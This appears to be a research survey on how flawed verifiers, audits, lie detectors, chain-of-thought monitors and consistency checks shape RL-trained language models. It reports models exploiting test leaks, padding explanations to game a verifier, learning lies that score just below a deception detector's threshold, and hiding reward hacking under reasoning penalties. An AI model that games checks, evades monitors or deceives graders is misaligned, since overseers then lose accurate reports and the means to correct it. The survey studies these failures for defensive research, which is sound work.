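Larger coding tasks give models more room for shortcuts. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team trains models on real software changes from GitHub. The team restores a project to its state before a fix, asks the model to make the fix, and runs tests taken from the original change. Each set of tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

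Such tests can still check something other than what the instructions ask for. The team built an AI judge that explores each project and assesses whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Compared with human labels, the judge was better at assessing clarity than at assessing whether the tests matched. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third about the same.

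The team also reviewed the model's recorded actions for illegitimate ways of passing. Some shortcuts come from leaks in the environment, where the set-up leaves useful information or a weak point within the model's reach. Others arise when the model searches for an existing solution. Developers can close known leaks before training. After the team had closed several, attempts that tried to use leaks passed less often than the average of 60%. Attempts in which the model retrieved existing solution material were 4.3% of the total, but 72% of them passed. Retrieving solutions was therefore still associated with passing after those leaks were closed, though this doesn't prove that it caused the success, since solutions may be easier to find for easier tasks.

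The team therefore added a monitor that searches the record of each attempt for suspicious patterns and penalises them. An AI reviewer periodically checks recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut and adds them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems. The first two rows are the team's figures and the third is their sum.

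| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests at all | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The overall pass rate fell while the clean pass rate rose, so a developer who looked only at passed tests would have preferred the model that cheated more. The team credits the improvement to task filtering and monitoring together, but these figures compare training with and without the monitor. The monitor also determines which passes count as clean. If it misses a shortcut during training, that shortcut earns the full reward and then counts as honest work in the evaluation. The team expects stronger models to find new shortcuts and argues that the verifier has to keep improving along with the model.

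### Which flaws do the most damage?

The Qwen experiments had no exact measure of legitimate work. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower task that makes one possible. The model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, naming the features that decided the outcome, such as the user's role or the tool involved. There are only ten features and 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each situation. The true score falls when an explanation leaves out a relevant feature or adds an irrelevant one.

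A 4-billion-parameter model was trained against seven kinds of flawed verifier while an exact verifier scored every output in the background. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---:|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
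| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing features and ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Treats similar features as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

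The third verifier in the table shows reward hacking most clearly. Naming every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three had determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, this verifier's score on new rules reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of 150 training steps all its answers earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. Its reasons drifted, and this had no effect on the reward.

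The outdated rules did little harm, even though they often led to the wrong score. Training compares answers with others in the same group, so a verifier can get the scores wrong as long as it mostly ranks the answers correctly. The researchers used this to test verifiers before training, by measuring how often each one scored the worse of two explanations higher. The verifier that checked only decisions did so about half the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded padding did so 21% of the time. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, verifiers that tended to score too high did more damage than those that tended to score too low, because scoring too high can reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while scoring too low mostly leaves good answers unrewarded.

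A random error rate of 15% was harmful here, although Plesner and colleagues found a similar rate harmless. The two rates aren't comparable, because the 15% here applies to each feature. With ten features, $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, of the explanations contain at least one misread feature. How much noise is tolerable depends on what the verifier gets wrong and how often that error enters a single reward.

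The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The padding verifier again did worse than the exact one in all ten comparisons, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22, and they could not explain why it was smaller. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

### Errors that training doesn't amplify

The flaws that test suites have in practice may do less damage than flaws planted by researchers. Zhang tested this in an experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analysis in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks, rewarding one copy based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other based on a newer set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran the comparison five times, with 400 training steps per run, and scored both models on new tasks with the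 larger kind of test suite.

The model trained on the weaker tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Its training reward was 8.37 points higher than the other model's, so the weak tests had inflated its reward without noticeably harming its performance. Zhang had also correctly predicted where the rewarded errors would appear, by sampling programs from the model before training and noting which tasks accepted wrong ones. On those tasks, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test suite, compared with 2% on the rest.

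Some of these programs were correct and failed only because of faults in the larger suite. In an analysis not planned in advance, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases and judged 48% to be wrong. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded errors didn't grow during training, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making without causing new ones.

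There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Li and colleagues start from an idealised form of RLVR in which the model pays a cost for moving away from its original behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the cost. If a correct program and a wrong one both earn 1, the exponential factor is the same for both. A model that used to write three correct programs for every wrong one that passed would keep that ratio. Training makes programs that pass more common, but it neither favours the wrong ones nor removes them.

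Actual training departs from this ideal because a model uses the same parameters for different problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in Zhang's models stayed limited because each was specific to one task, while an error that passes the tests on every task could spread. They haven't tested this on language models. Zhang's models were also small and their mistakes looked like honest attempts, so the result doesn't show what a stronger model would do if it could recognise a weak test. Even where the damage was small, incorrect programs could still earn reward.

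### Adding audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when reward rises while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. This falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is what the model loses as errors take over the accepted answers, and the right side is what it gains as more answers pass. For example, suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%. Correct answers then fall from 54% to 48%, although the reward has gone up by a third.

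The share of accepted answers that are wrong can grow for two reasons. First, the more common these errors already are, the more they influence the next update. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and hold errors back, which is one reason hacking grows in some experiments and not in others.

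A developer can't find these errors from the verifier's verdicts alone. Suppose two cases have the same verifier, model and questions, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The training records would look the same, because the rewards are the same. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only these records can tell the two cases apart, or be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. This result doesn't cover the Qwen team's monitor, which also uses a judgement from outside the verifier about which ways of working are legitimate.

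Audits supply the missing information about whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use them to adjust training so that known errors become less likely, and they remove any part of the adjustment that would change how fast overall acceptance rises. Because overall acceptance still rises at the same rate, fewer errors mean more correct answers. This result is guaranteed if the audits cover the errors the model makes and the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

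The researchers tried this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary RLVR, 99.4% of answers passed but 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and when they audited a quarter of them, 95.2% were correct.

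Auditing some of the answers can work, but cancelling the reward for each error auditors find may not be enough. In the earlier example, honest work earned 0.6 and the wrong kind of output earned 1. If auditors check a quarter of accepted answers and cancel the reward for each error, the wrong kind earns 0.75 on average. Adding a penalty of $L$ for each error found reduces this to $0.75 - 0.25L$, so honest work earns more if $L$ exceeds 0.6.

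This calculation assumes that an audit always recognises an error, as it did in the digit experiment, where the right answer was known. If a program or proof is beyond the auditor's understanding, some errors may pass both the verifier and the audit. If the model can find such an error, no penalty for detected errors will make the margin positive.

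## When does a penalty for detected deception produce honesty, and when concealment?

Economists who study crime have long asked how harsh a penalty must be when many offenders escape it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. If an offence brings in $Y$, the chance of conviction is $p$ and the punishment is as bad as a fine of $f$, the offender expects a utility of

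$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ is the value the offender puts on an amount of money. For someone who cares only about the average amount, this comes to $Y - pf$. If honest work would bring in $A$, crime doesn't pay when $pf > Y - A$. The chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain.

A 50% chance of a fine of 100 deters a risk-neutral offender as well as a 1% chance of a fine of 5,000. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only moves it from one person to another, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them heavily. Becker didn't think real offenders were risk-neutral. The data he cites on seven felonies suggest that they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, which in his model means that they like risk. Training that maximises average reward is closer to the risk-neutral case.

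Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked how to keep reports honest when checking them is expensive. A firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm knows what the project earned unless someone pays for an audit. In his basic contract, the firm pays a fixed sum without an audit. If it says it can't pay that sum, auditors check its books and it pays less.

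Townsend also showed that auditing only some of these claims, chosen at random, can be better for both sides. Suppose the firm owes 60 if the project earned 100, and 30 if it earned 40 (invented figures). A firm that earned 100 keeps 40 by telling the truth. If it claims to have earned 40, it keeps 70 if it isn't audited and, under a harsh contract, nothing if it is. Auditing 43% of low claims removes the gain from lying, because a lying firm would then keep 0.57 × 70 on average, which is just under 40. Harsher penalties could lower the share of claims audited further, but not to zero, because without any audits nothing would deter lying.

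Both results hold only if the liar can't lower the chance of detection by lying differently. In Becker's model, that chance depends on how much the state spends on enforcement. In Townsend's model, an audit always reveals the truth.

### Why a good average is not enough

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a penalty of this kind into the training of a language model. An undetected lie earns 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The undetected lie earns the most because the researchers assume that ordinary labellers, who can't see through it, like it better than the truth. If the detector catches a lie with probability $p$, the lie earns

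$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

on average. The margin for truth is $1 - (2-3p) = 3p - 1$, which is positive once detection exceeds one third. At 70% detection, a lie would earn −0.1 on average and the truth would be far ahead. Yet some models that Cundy and Gleave trained with detectors well above the one-third mark lied in more than 85% of their answers.

The detector gives each answer a score and flags those above a threshold, so it flags a particular answer either every time or never. A detection rate of 70% means that 70% of the lies in some sample score above the threshold and the other 30% are never flagged. The calculation, however, treats the detection of each lie as random.

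The chance of detection is therefore a function of the answer, $p(y)$. If the penalty for a detected lie is $F$, a lie $y$ earns

$$2 - p(y)\,(2+F).$$

For a lie that the detector never flags, this is 2 whether $F$ is 1 or 1,000. If the system can find one such lie, the margin is −1, and training can reinforce that lie just as it reinforces a wrong answer that an automatic checker always accepts.

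Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that undetected deception is the best policy under their rewards. They wanted to know whether training would produce that policy.

### Training against a lie detector

DolusChat is a collection of about 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

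The detector is a simple statistical model that estimates whether an answer is a lie from a language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes while processing the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples, as if an expensive expert had labelled them. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers (false positives). The detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

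Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers in each remaining example. An expert reviewed every answer the detector flagged, so an honest answer flagged by mistake lost no reward. The formula that turned rewards into choices made labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. Labellers would therefore choose the truth in most comparisons once the detector caught more than about 38% of lies, a slightly higher threshold than one third.

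The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these choices in two ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training uses fixed pairs of existing answers and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one relative to the other. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers of its own to each question, and a separate reward model trained to predict the labellers' choices scores them. Another language model, which agreed with human judgements 91% of the time, then judged the trained models' answers to new questions.

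The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of answers that were lies after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the main GRPO results, deception jumped to over 85% once detection fell below about 70% to 75%, although an appendix gives a turning point nearer 60% for the same set-up. Nearly all of these lies escaped the detector used in training. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, partly in cases where the background facts said somebody was forcing it to lie, so DPO at its worst was no more honest than the original model.

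### What kept some of the models honest

DPO and GRPO used the same labels, so the difference can't come from the incentive. Cundy and Gleave attribute it to exploration. A model in GRPO tries several answers to each question and gets a score for each, so training can reinforce the kind of lie that succeeds. DPO has only one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to tell why one lie did better than another. Its models seem to have learned roughly how often labellers preferred lies, but not which lies escape detection. Honesty under DPO was correlated with the objective but not required by it, because a higher-scoring policy existed that training didn't find.

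Staying close to an earlier stage of the same model, which rarely lied, also helped. GRPO here includes a penalty for moving away from that reference model, and $\beta$ again sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose, but when $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, $\beta$ mattered much less.

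The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain the effect. If an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, training multiplies the lie's odds relative to the truth by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 150 when $\beta = 0.2$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. These figures only illustrate the effect, because the reward model's scores have their own scale. The truth stays more common only if the reference model produces it more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the undetected lie. The KL penalty also holds back every other change, including improvements in ability, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of $\beta$.

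A more accurate detector worked partly by letting fewer lies through, which left the reward model with fewer examples from which to learn what undetected lies have in common. To imitate a more capable reward model, the researchers trained one directly on the true rewards, including whether the detector had flagged each lie. With this reward model, GRPO needed a detection rate of about 75% to produce honest models, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same appendix. The same detector could therefore stop being good enough once the reward model learned more from the same data.

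The evidence on model size is unclear. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Below that rate, the results were too noisy to show a trend with model size. Detectors built on larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, were somewhat more accurate, so larger models' lies may be easier to detect. But larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what goes undetected, and Cundy and Gleave leave open which effect would be stronger.

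"Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion" recommends using a detector that catches more than 90% of relevant lies, along with training methods that explore little and keep the model close to a trusted one. It also recommends keeping a second monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the first. In the paper's experiment, the deceptive GRPO model's answers mostly scored just below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have exposed much of the deception while raising more false alarms. The second monitor works only while it stays separate, because a developer who keeps retraining until it flags nothing is also selecting for models it can't catch.

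The experiment used one dataset, simulated labellers and a starting model that its developers had already trained to be honest, so the detection rates at which behaviour changed probably apply only to this set-up. It also didn't measure whether answers were useful, so it can't show how much usefulness developers would give up for honesty.

### Random checks and larger fines

Townsend's random audits avoid the detector's main weakness, because lying differently doesn't change the chance of an audit. In Cundy and Gleave's data, half the answers are lies. A detector that flags 80% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers sends 40.5% of all answers to the experts. If the experts reviewed the same number at random, each lie would have a 40.5% chance of being reviewed and would earn 0.79 on average, less than the truth. Honesty would then be required, as long as the experts recognise every lie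 they review. Cundy and Gleave make a similar comparison in an appendix and agree that the detector has no clear advantage over random checks in this case.

Detectors can save a lot of expert review when lies are rare. If 1% of answers are lies, the same detector sends only 1.8% of answers to the experts and still catches 80% of the lies, while randomly checking the same number of answers would catch only 1.8% of them. But this saving holds only if the model doesn't learn to get past the detector.

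Becker's remedy for rare checks is a larger fine. With random checks on 1.8% of answers, any fine above about 54 gives the truth a higher average reward than lying. But some training algorithms can't use such a fine. GRPO commonly divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose the checks set the rewards directly, the fine is 60, and a group contains one truthful answer and seven lies. In 88% of such groups, the experts check none of the lies. The truthful answer then has the lowest reward, and after the division it scores about −2.6 while each lie scores +0.4. In the other 12%, the experts check at least one lie and fine it, but the division shrinks the fine, and the truthful answer scores only about +0.3. Training therefore makes the truth rarer even though it has the higher average reward. Raising the fine to 6,000 would hardly change these scores.

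Large fines also increase the harm from false positives. Suppose developers fine every flagged answer 100 without an expert review, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. An honest answer then earns an average of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so a system would do better to say something too vague to flag and earn zero. Similarly, in the economics of auditing, *Imperfect Audits, Deterministic Incentive Regimes and Leverage* points out that when audits can be disputed, even honest borrowers prefer smaller penalties for dishonesty.

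Cundy and Gleave tried skipping the expert review and immediately giving −1 to every flagged answer, honest or not. In a typical set-up with 60,000 lies, this saves 48,600 reviews. When the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, most answers were still honest, but above 90%, deception rose again. The researchers tentatively suggest that the many wrongly flagged honest answers gave the reward model extra information about what the detector flags. Pushing the detector to catch nearly every lie could therefore increase deception.

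### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A model that intends to cheat sometimes says so in these steps, which makes them useful for detecting misconduct and tempting to penalise. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised suspicious reasoning in an experiment that Cundy and Gleave compare with their own. The penalty made reward hacking less visible but did not end it.

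OpenAI now advises developers not to penalise a model's chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and proposed guidelines for doing so. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that help set the reward. Under these guidelines, graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and a live monitor should look for misaligned actions and be able to pause the run.

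If a deception detector's output affects the reward, training favours whatever avoids being flagged. Using the detector only to alert a person removes that pressure, so the model's reasoning is more likely to remain informative, but nothing in the reward then requires that reasoning to be honest.

Developers can easily expose a model's chain of thought to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's account, describes how graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer examined the evidence that this had not damaged OpenAI's ability to monitor the models, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Exposing reasoning to a grader evidently doesn't always make the reasoning useless for monitoring. The amount of harm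 presumably depends on whether candid reasoning lowers the score.

According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. It also isolates frontier models during training, with no live internet access, because it can't yet depend on their alignment alone.

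### Paying for admissions

A penalty gives a system a reason to hide its misbehavior. OpenAI's confession training, from December 2025, changes this incentive by rewarding a truthful admission separately from the task. A model that admits to cheating on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating.

Suppose, in a simplified version with invented figures, that a judge gives a reward of 1 for any account of the model's behaviour that the judge believes. A true admission of cheating receives 1 because the judge knows where to look and can easily confirm it. A false denial also receives 1 unless the judge discovers the cheating, which happens with probability $p$, so its average reward is $1-p$. Admitting therefore has a margin of $p$ over denying, which is positive even when the chance of discovery is only 10%. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, the margin at a 10% chance of detection is −0.7.

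If the model can find a denial that the judge never detects as false, the margin falls to zero. This is better than −1 because the model gains nothing by lying, but it also has no incentive to be honest. Training could settle on either answer, and a judge that rates some false denials as more convincing than true admissions would push the model towards the denials.

The model still gains from cheating, because its reward for the task is the same whether or not it admits to it. Its admissions can help developers find faults in their tests, but they don't deter the model from exploiting those faults. If developers took away the reward gained by cheating whenever a model admitted to it, the model could keep that reward by lying, so it would have the same reason to hide its cheating as before.

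## What do consistency checks and cross-examination require of a system?

A penalty for lying works only if somebody finds out that an answer is false. A judge who can't tell whether an answer is false can still notice when two answers contradict each other. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one number is wrong, because no team wins the cup without getting past the group stage. The judge can see this without knowing anything about the players, but can't tell from the contradiction which number is wrong.

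Contradictory probabilities also cost a forecaster money if it trades on them. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5, which add up to 1.1. If it uses these probabilities as prices, it will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells the forecaster both bets collects 1.10. Exactly one bet pays out, so the trader pays back 1 and keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains.

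A designer can use this guaranteed profit as a penalty. True probabilities always add up to 1, so a forecaster who reports them is never penalized. For the same reason, neither is a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99 on a day when rain is likely.

### Finding errors in a stronger system

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is the founding study of such checks for AI. It uses rules about how the correct answers to related questions must relate to each other. If a system's answers break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong.

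The first test was on chess, where programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). A beginner can't tell whether a rating is right, but knows that rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change it. The table shows how often ratings differed when they should have matched.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
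|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

In one position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance.

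Large errors were rare, and they became rarer as the program grew stronger. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did, so an examiner facing a strong system may need a capable search program too.

To test the consistency of forecasts, Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions with 1,220 variants. GPT-3.5-turbo seriously broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1 in 53% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 11%. A harder check used Bayes' rule, by which the chance of $A$ times the chance of $B$ given $A$ must equal the chance of $B$ times the chance of $A$ given $B$. GPT-3.5-turbo seriously broke this rule in 69% of cases and GPT-4 in 59%, so the harder check still revealed frequent errors in the model that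 did much better on the easier one.

The third test was legal judgment, where even experts disagree about the right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. A second model judged human rights cases. When the researchers reworded the fact that most influenced this model's decision, half of its findings of "no violation" flipped.

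None of these systems had any evident reason to lie. The checks found mistakes, and a system that passes them may still be wrong, as Fluri and colleagues point out.

### Training for consistency

Among existing forecasters, the more consistent ones also tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models on ten checks and scored violations by a trader's guaranteed profit. For forecasts $p$ and $q$ of an event and its negation, the profit in their version of the market is

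$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

This score is zero when $p + q = 1$ and about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, but they score about 0.06 because the market penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. To see whether consistency itself improves accuracy, the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A forecaster can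 also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both accuracy and consistency by training a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading the reasoning behind its forecasts on related questions. The training objective gave about equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares this method with alternatives. Error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Inconsistency here means that the forecasts for a full set of possibilities don't add up to 1.

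| Method | Change in error | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the reasoning behind the forecasts | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the numbers consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the consistency penalty left accuracy about the same. The penalty improved consistency, while most of the extra accuracy came from the reasoning. Two of the alternatives were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the full method, and one of them was less accurate than the forecasts it started from.

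When consistency is the whole reward, accuracy can collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes rewarding a model for agreeing with its own other answers. At first, the model did about as well as models trained on the true answers, but later, training began to favour agreement over correctness. In an experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and training mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, which was the easiest way to be consistent.

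Giving consistency a smaller share of the reward avoids this. *Weather-R1* (2026) gives a weight of 0.6 to a correct answer, 0.3 to reasoning that supports the answer given, and 0.1 to the right format, so a wrong answer with matching reasoning can earn at most 0.4. Another option is to hold one side of the comparison constant. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) rewards a model when its verdict on a whole set of rules fits the verdicts on each separate rule. The separate verdicts come from a copy of the model made before training, so training can't create agreement by changing them. But if those verdicts are wrong, training rewards the model for agreeing with them.

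Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of it to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. It generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum. Each of the seven methods reduced sycophancy in at most 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that pressure for consistency removes behaviour that varies between attempts and reinforces stable behaviour. If so, the lies most likely to survive are those a model tells the same way every time. They also found that much of the reduction in reward hacking came from training on the model's own outputs, whether or not those outputs had been selected for consistency.

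### Questioning a copy

A system can avoid contradicting itself by being vague. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this happened in OpenAI's 2019 research on debate, in which two debaters argue before a judge who knows less than they do. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice.

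If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range does contain two primes, but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime is 7. When the opponent objects to the double counting, the debater can say that 5 was excluded, and when the opponent objects that 7 is the only prime in the range, the debater can say that 5 was included.

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what a claim means to suit each objection. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the rules require saving a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy hasn't seen what followed, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the current objection. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the double counting, and if it says no, the opponent attacks the second claim. If it answers at random, the opponent can question it repeatedly from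 the same saved state and show the judge two conflicting answers. If yes and no are equally likely, the chance that ten answers all agree is 1 in 512.

A dishonest debater has to commit to one meaning, which puts the flaw at a specific point in the argument, but the opponent still has to find it.

Barnes and colleagues also met the problem in debates between people about physics. In a question about a floating iceberg with an air bubble in it, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. People can't be copied, so they proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who hears only the early part of the debate and then answers the question. They thought cross-examination helped, but they reported no controlled comparison. They also worried about evasive answers. In training, a debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of the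 same model, and they suspected that such a game has no equilibrium.

### Provers in separate rooms

Police question suspects separately for a similar reason, and complexity theory shows how much separate questioning helps. Suppose a short rule describes an enormous map, and a prover claims the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The full colouring is too long for the verifier to read. If the verifier asks the prover for the colours of two neighbours, the prover can answer "red" and "green" even if no valid colouring exists.

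With two provers in separate rooms, the verifier can ask one about a country and the other about its neighbour, or ask both about the same country. Neither prover knows the other's question, so they can be sure of agreeing about the same country only if they both answer from a single colouring fixed in advance. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring gives two neighbours the same colour, and a random pair of questions may reveal the clash.

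If only one of a map's million borders were bad, the verifier would rarely check it. In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this problem with the method for checking sums described earlier. They turned the claim that the colouring has no fault into a claim about a sum, which the verifier checks by questioning one prover. At the end, the verifier needs a few values that depend on the colouring. It can't work these out, so it gets them from the other prover. Even if the colouring has only one fault, the verifier then rejects it with high probability.

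Their theorem is written MIP = NEXP. *MIP* is the counterpart of IP with several separated provers instead of one. *NEXP* resembles NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long, so a question of 100 symbols might need a certificate of $2^{100}$ symbols. A single prover can prove answers only to questions in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is smaller than NEXP. Barnes and colleagues report that adding cross-examination to debate gives the same increase, from PSPACE to NEXP, with the saved copy serving as the second prover.

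The theorem depends on keeping the provers separate. They may agree on any strategy beforehand, so they can be copies of one model, but they must not learn each other's questions. If they could communicate during the questioning, they could make up two different colours, as a single prover can. For AI systems, a shared memory or access to the debate transcript would break the separation, and so could a question whose wording reveals what the opponent is about to attack.

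Greater ability doesn't help a dishonest prover as long as the separation holds, but the honest side needs unlimited computing power, as in the single-prover theorem. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that debaters with realistic limits can establish only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and a verifier to check quickly. Cross-examination doesn't help an honest debater who knows that an argument contains an error but can't find it.

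### When does a coherent lie become too expensive?

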